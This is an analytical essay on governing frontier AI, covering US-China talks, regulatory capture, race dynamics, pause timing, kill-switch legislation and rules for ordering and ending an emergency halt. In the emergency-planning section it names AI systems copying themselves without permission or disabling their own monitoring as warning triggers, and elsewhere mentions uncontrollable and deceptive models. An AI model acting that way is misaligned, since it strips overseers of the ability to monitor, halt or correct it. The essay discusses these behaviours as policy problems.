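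The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control. Neither side has announced a common safety standard, a limit on development or a way to verify compliance with either. A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, so it mostly serves emergency response. For managing the transition itself, the talks have so far produced little beyond an agreement to keep talking.

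### Capture, rivals and timing

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Expensive tests and licences can indeed protect large companies from small competitors, and the proposal comes from the head of a large company.

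Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and might forestall stronger laws. Amodei asked for more in his November principles than Hashim found in the draft, but the episode is a good reason to judge such proposals by their text. The best protection against both kinds of capture is a regulator that sets its own standards and employs its own experts. Cohen similarly calls for AI expertise that the companies do not own. Exempting small developers of weaker models would address much of the worry about competition.

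The fear of losing to rivals is harder to answer. Suppose a leading country is six months ahead and its competitor never waits. A 90-day wait for each generation would use up the lead in two generations, and a 14-day wait would use it up in about thirteen. The leader would have given up its advantage without making the competitor any more careful. Amodei proposes slowing the competitor too, by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres, and protecting the designs of American models from theft and copying.

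That might gain several months, but it is hard to reconcile with his hope of an agreement. China has little reason to accept limits that would lock in an American lead, and controls give it a strong reason to build its own chip industry. The objection also holds only if being overtaken is worse than a badly managed step. Which country builds the system matters a great deal if the danger is a hostile government that controls it perfectly, but matters little if the danger is that nobody can control it. People who disagree about pacing often disagree about which of these dangers is more likely.

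Critics also say that pauses come at the wrong time or cannot be enforced. Amodei thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 came too early. Models then could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, so studying them to make later systems safe would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. He believes that today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

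His argument about 2023 is fair for laboratory research but weaker for everything else. Laws, inspectorates and treaties also take years, and work on them could have started before the models were interesting. If politicians wait until a pause would be most useful to researchers, they may have no means of ordering one. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want to close this gap.

A waiting period is fairly easy to verify inside a cooperative company, because evaluators with access to its records could check which model its researchers used on which day. A limit on "capabilities" is much harder to verify, because people disagree about how to measure them. Voluntary rules are also subject to the unilateralist's curse, since they depend on every company complying. Amodei concedes that a single company breaking ranks would be enough to endanger everyone, even if all the others behaved safely.

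### Planning for an AI emergency

Even a well-governed step can go wrong, and officials would have little time to invent a response. A government needs to know beforehand who must report an incident, who may order a halt, and who can carry it out.

Existing proposals contain parts of such a plan. Amodei's principles include a duty to report serious incidents, and the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary the authority to order a halt. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). But a developer can shut down only the systems it runs. If a model's files have been stolen or published, or if copies are running elsewhere, officials will need help from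 the companies that operate data centres and networks, often in several countries. The plan and its rehearsals should include those companies.

Whoever has authority to order a halt also needs a rule for when to do so. A halt makes sense when the chance of disaster, multiplied by the damage the halt would prevent, exceeds the cost of the interruption. If shutting down a major AI service for a day costs $1 billion, and the feared disaster would cost $300 billion, any chance above one in 300 justifies a halt. Nearly all halts ordered at that threshold will prove unnecessary. An official who expects to be blamed for each false alarm will wait for much stronger evidence, so legislators should set the threshold in advance and protect officials who apply it.

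Astronomers already have a threshold for formal asteroid warnings, a 1% probability of impact, so nobody has to be brave to send one. AI has no comparable measure of danger yet, so a first version of a warning threshold for AI would have to use recognisable events, such as a system copying itself without permission or disabling its own monitoring.

There should also be a rule for restarting the system. Hospitals and banks that depend on it will press for its return within hours, and the developer will lose money every day it is off. If the developer alone decides when the system is safe again, it will be judging its own work under this pressure. An independent investigator should decide instead, and should have access to the company's records before the emergency starts.
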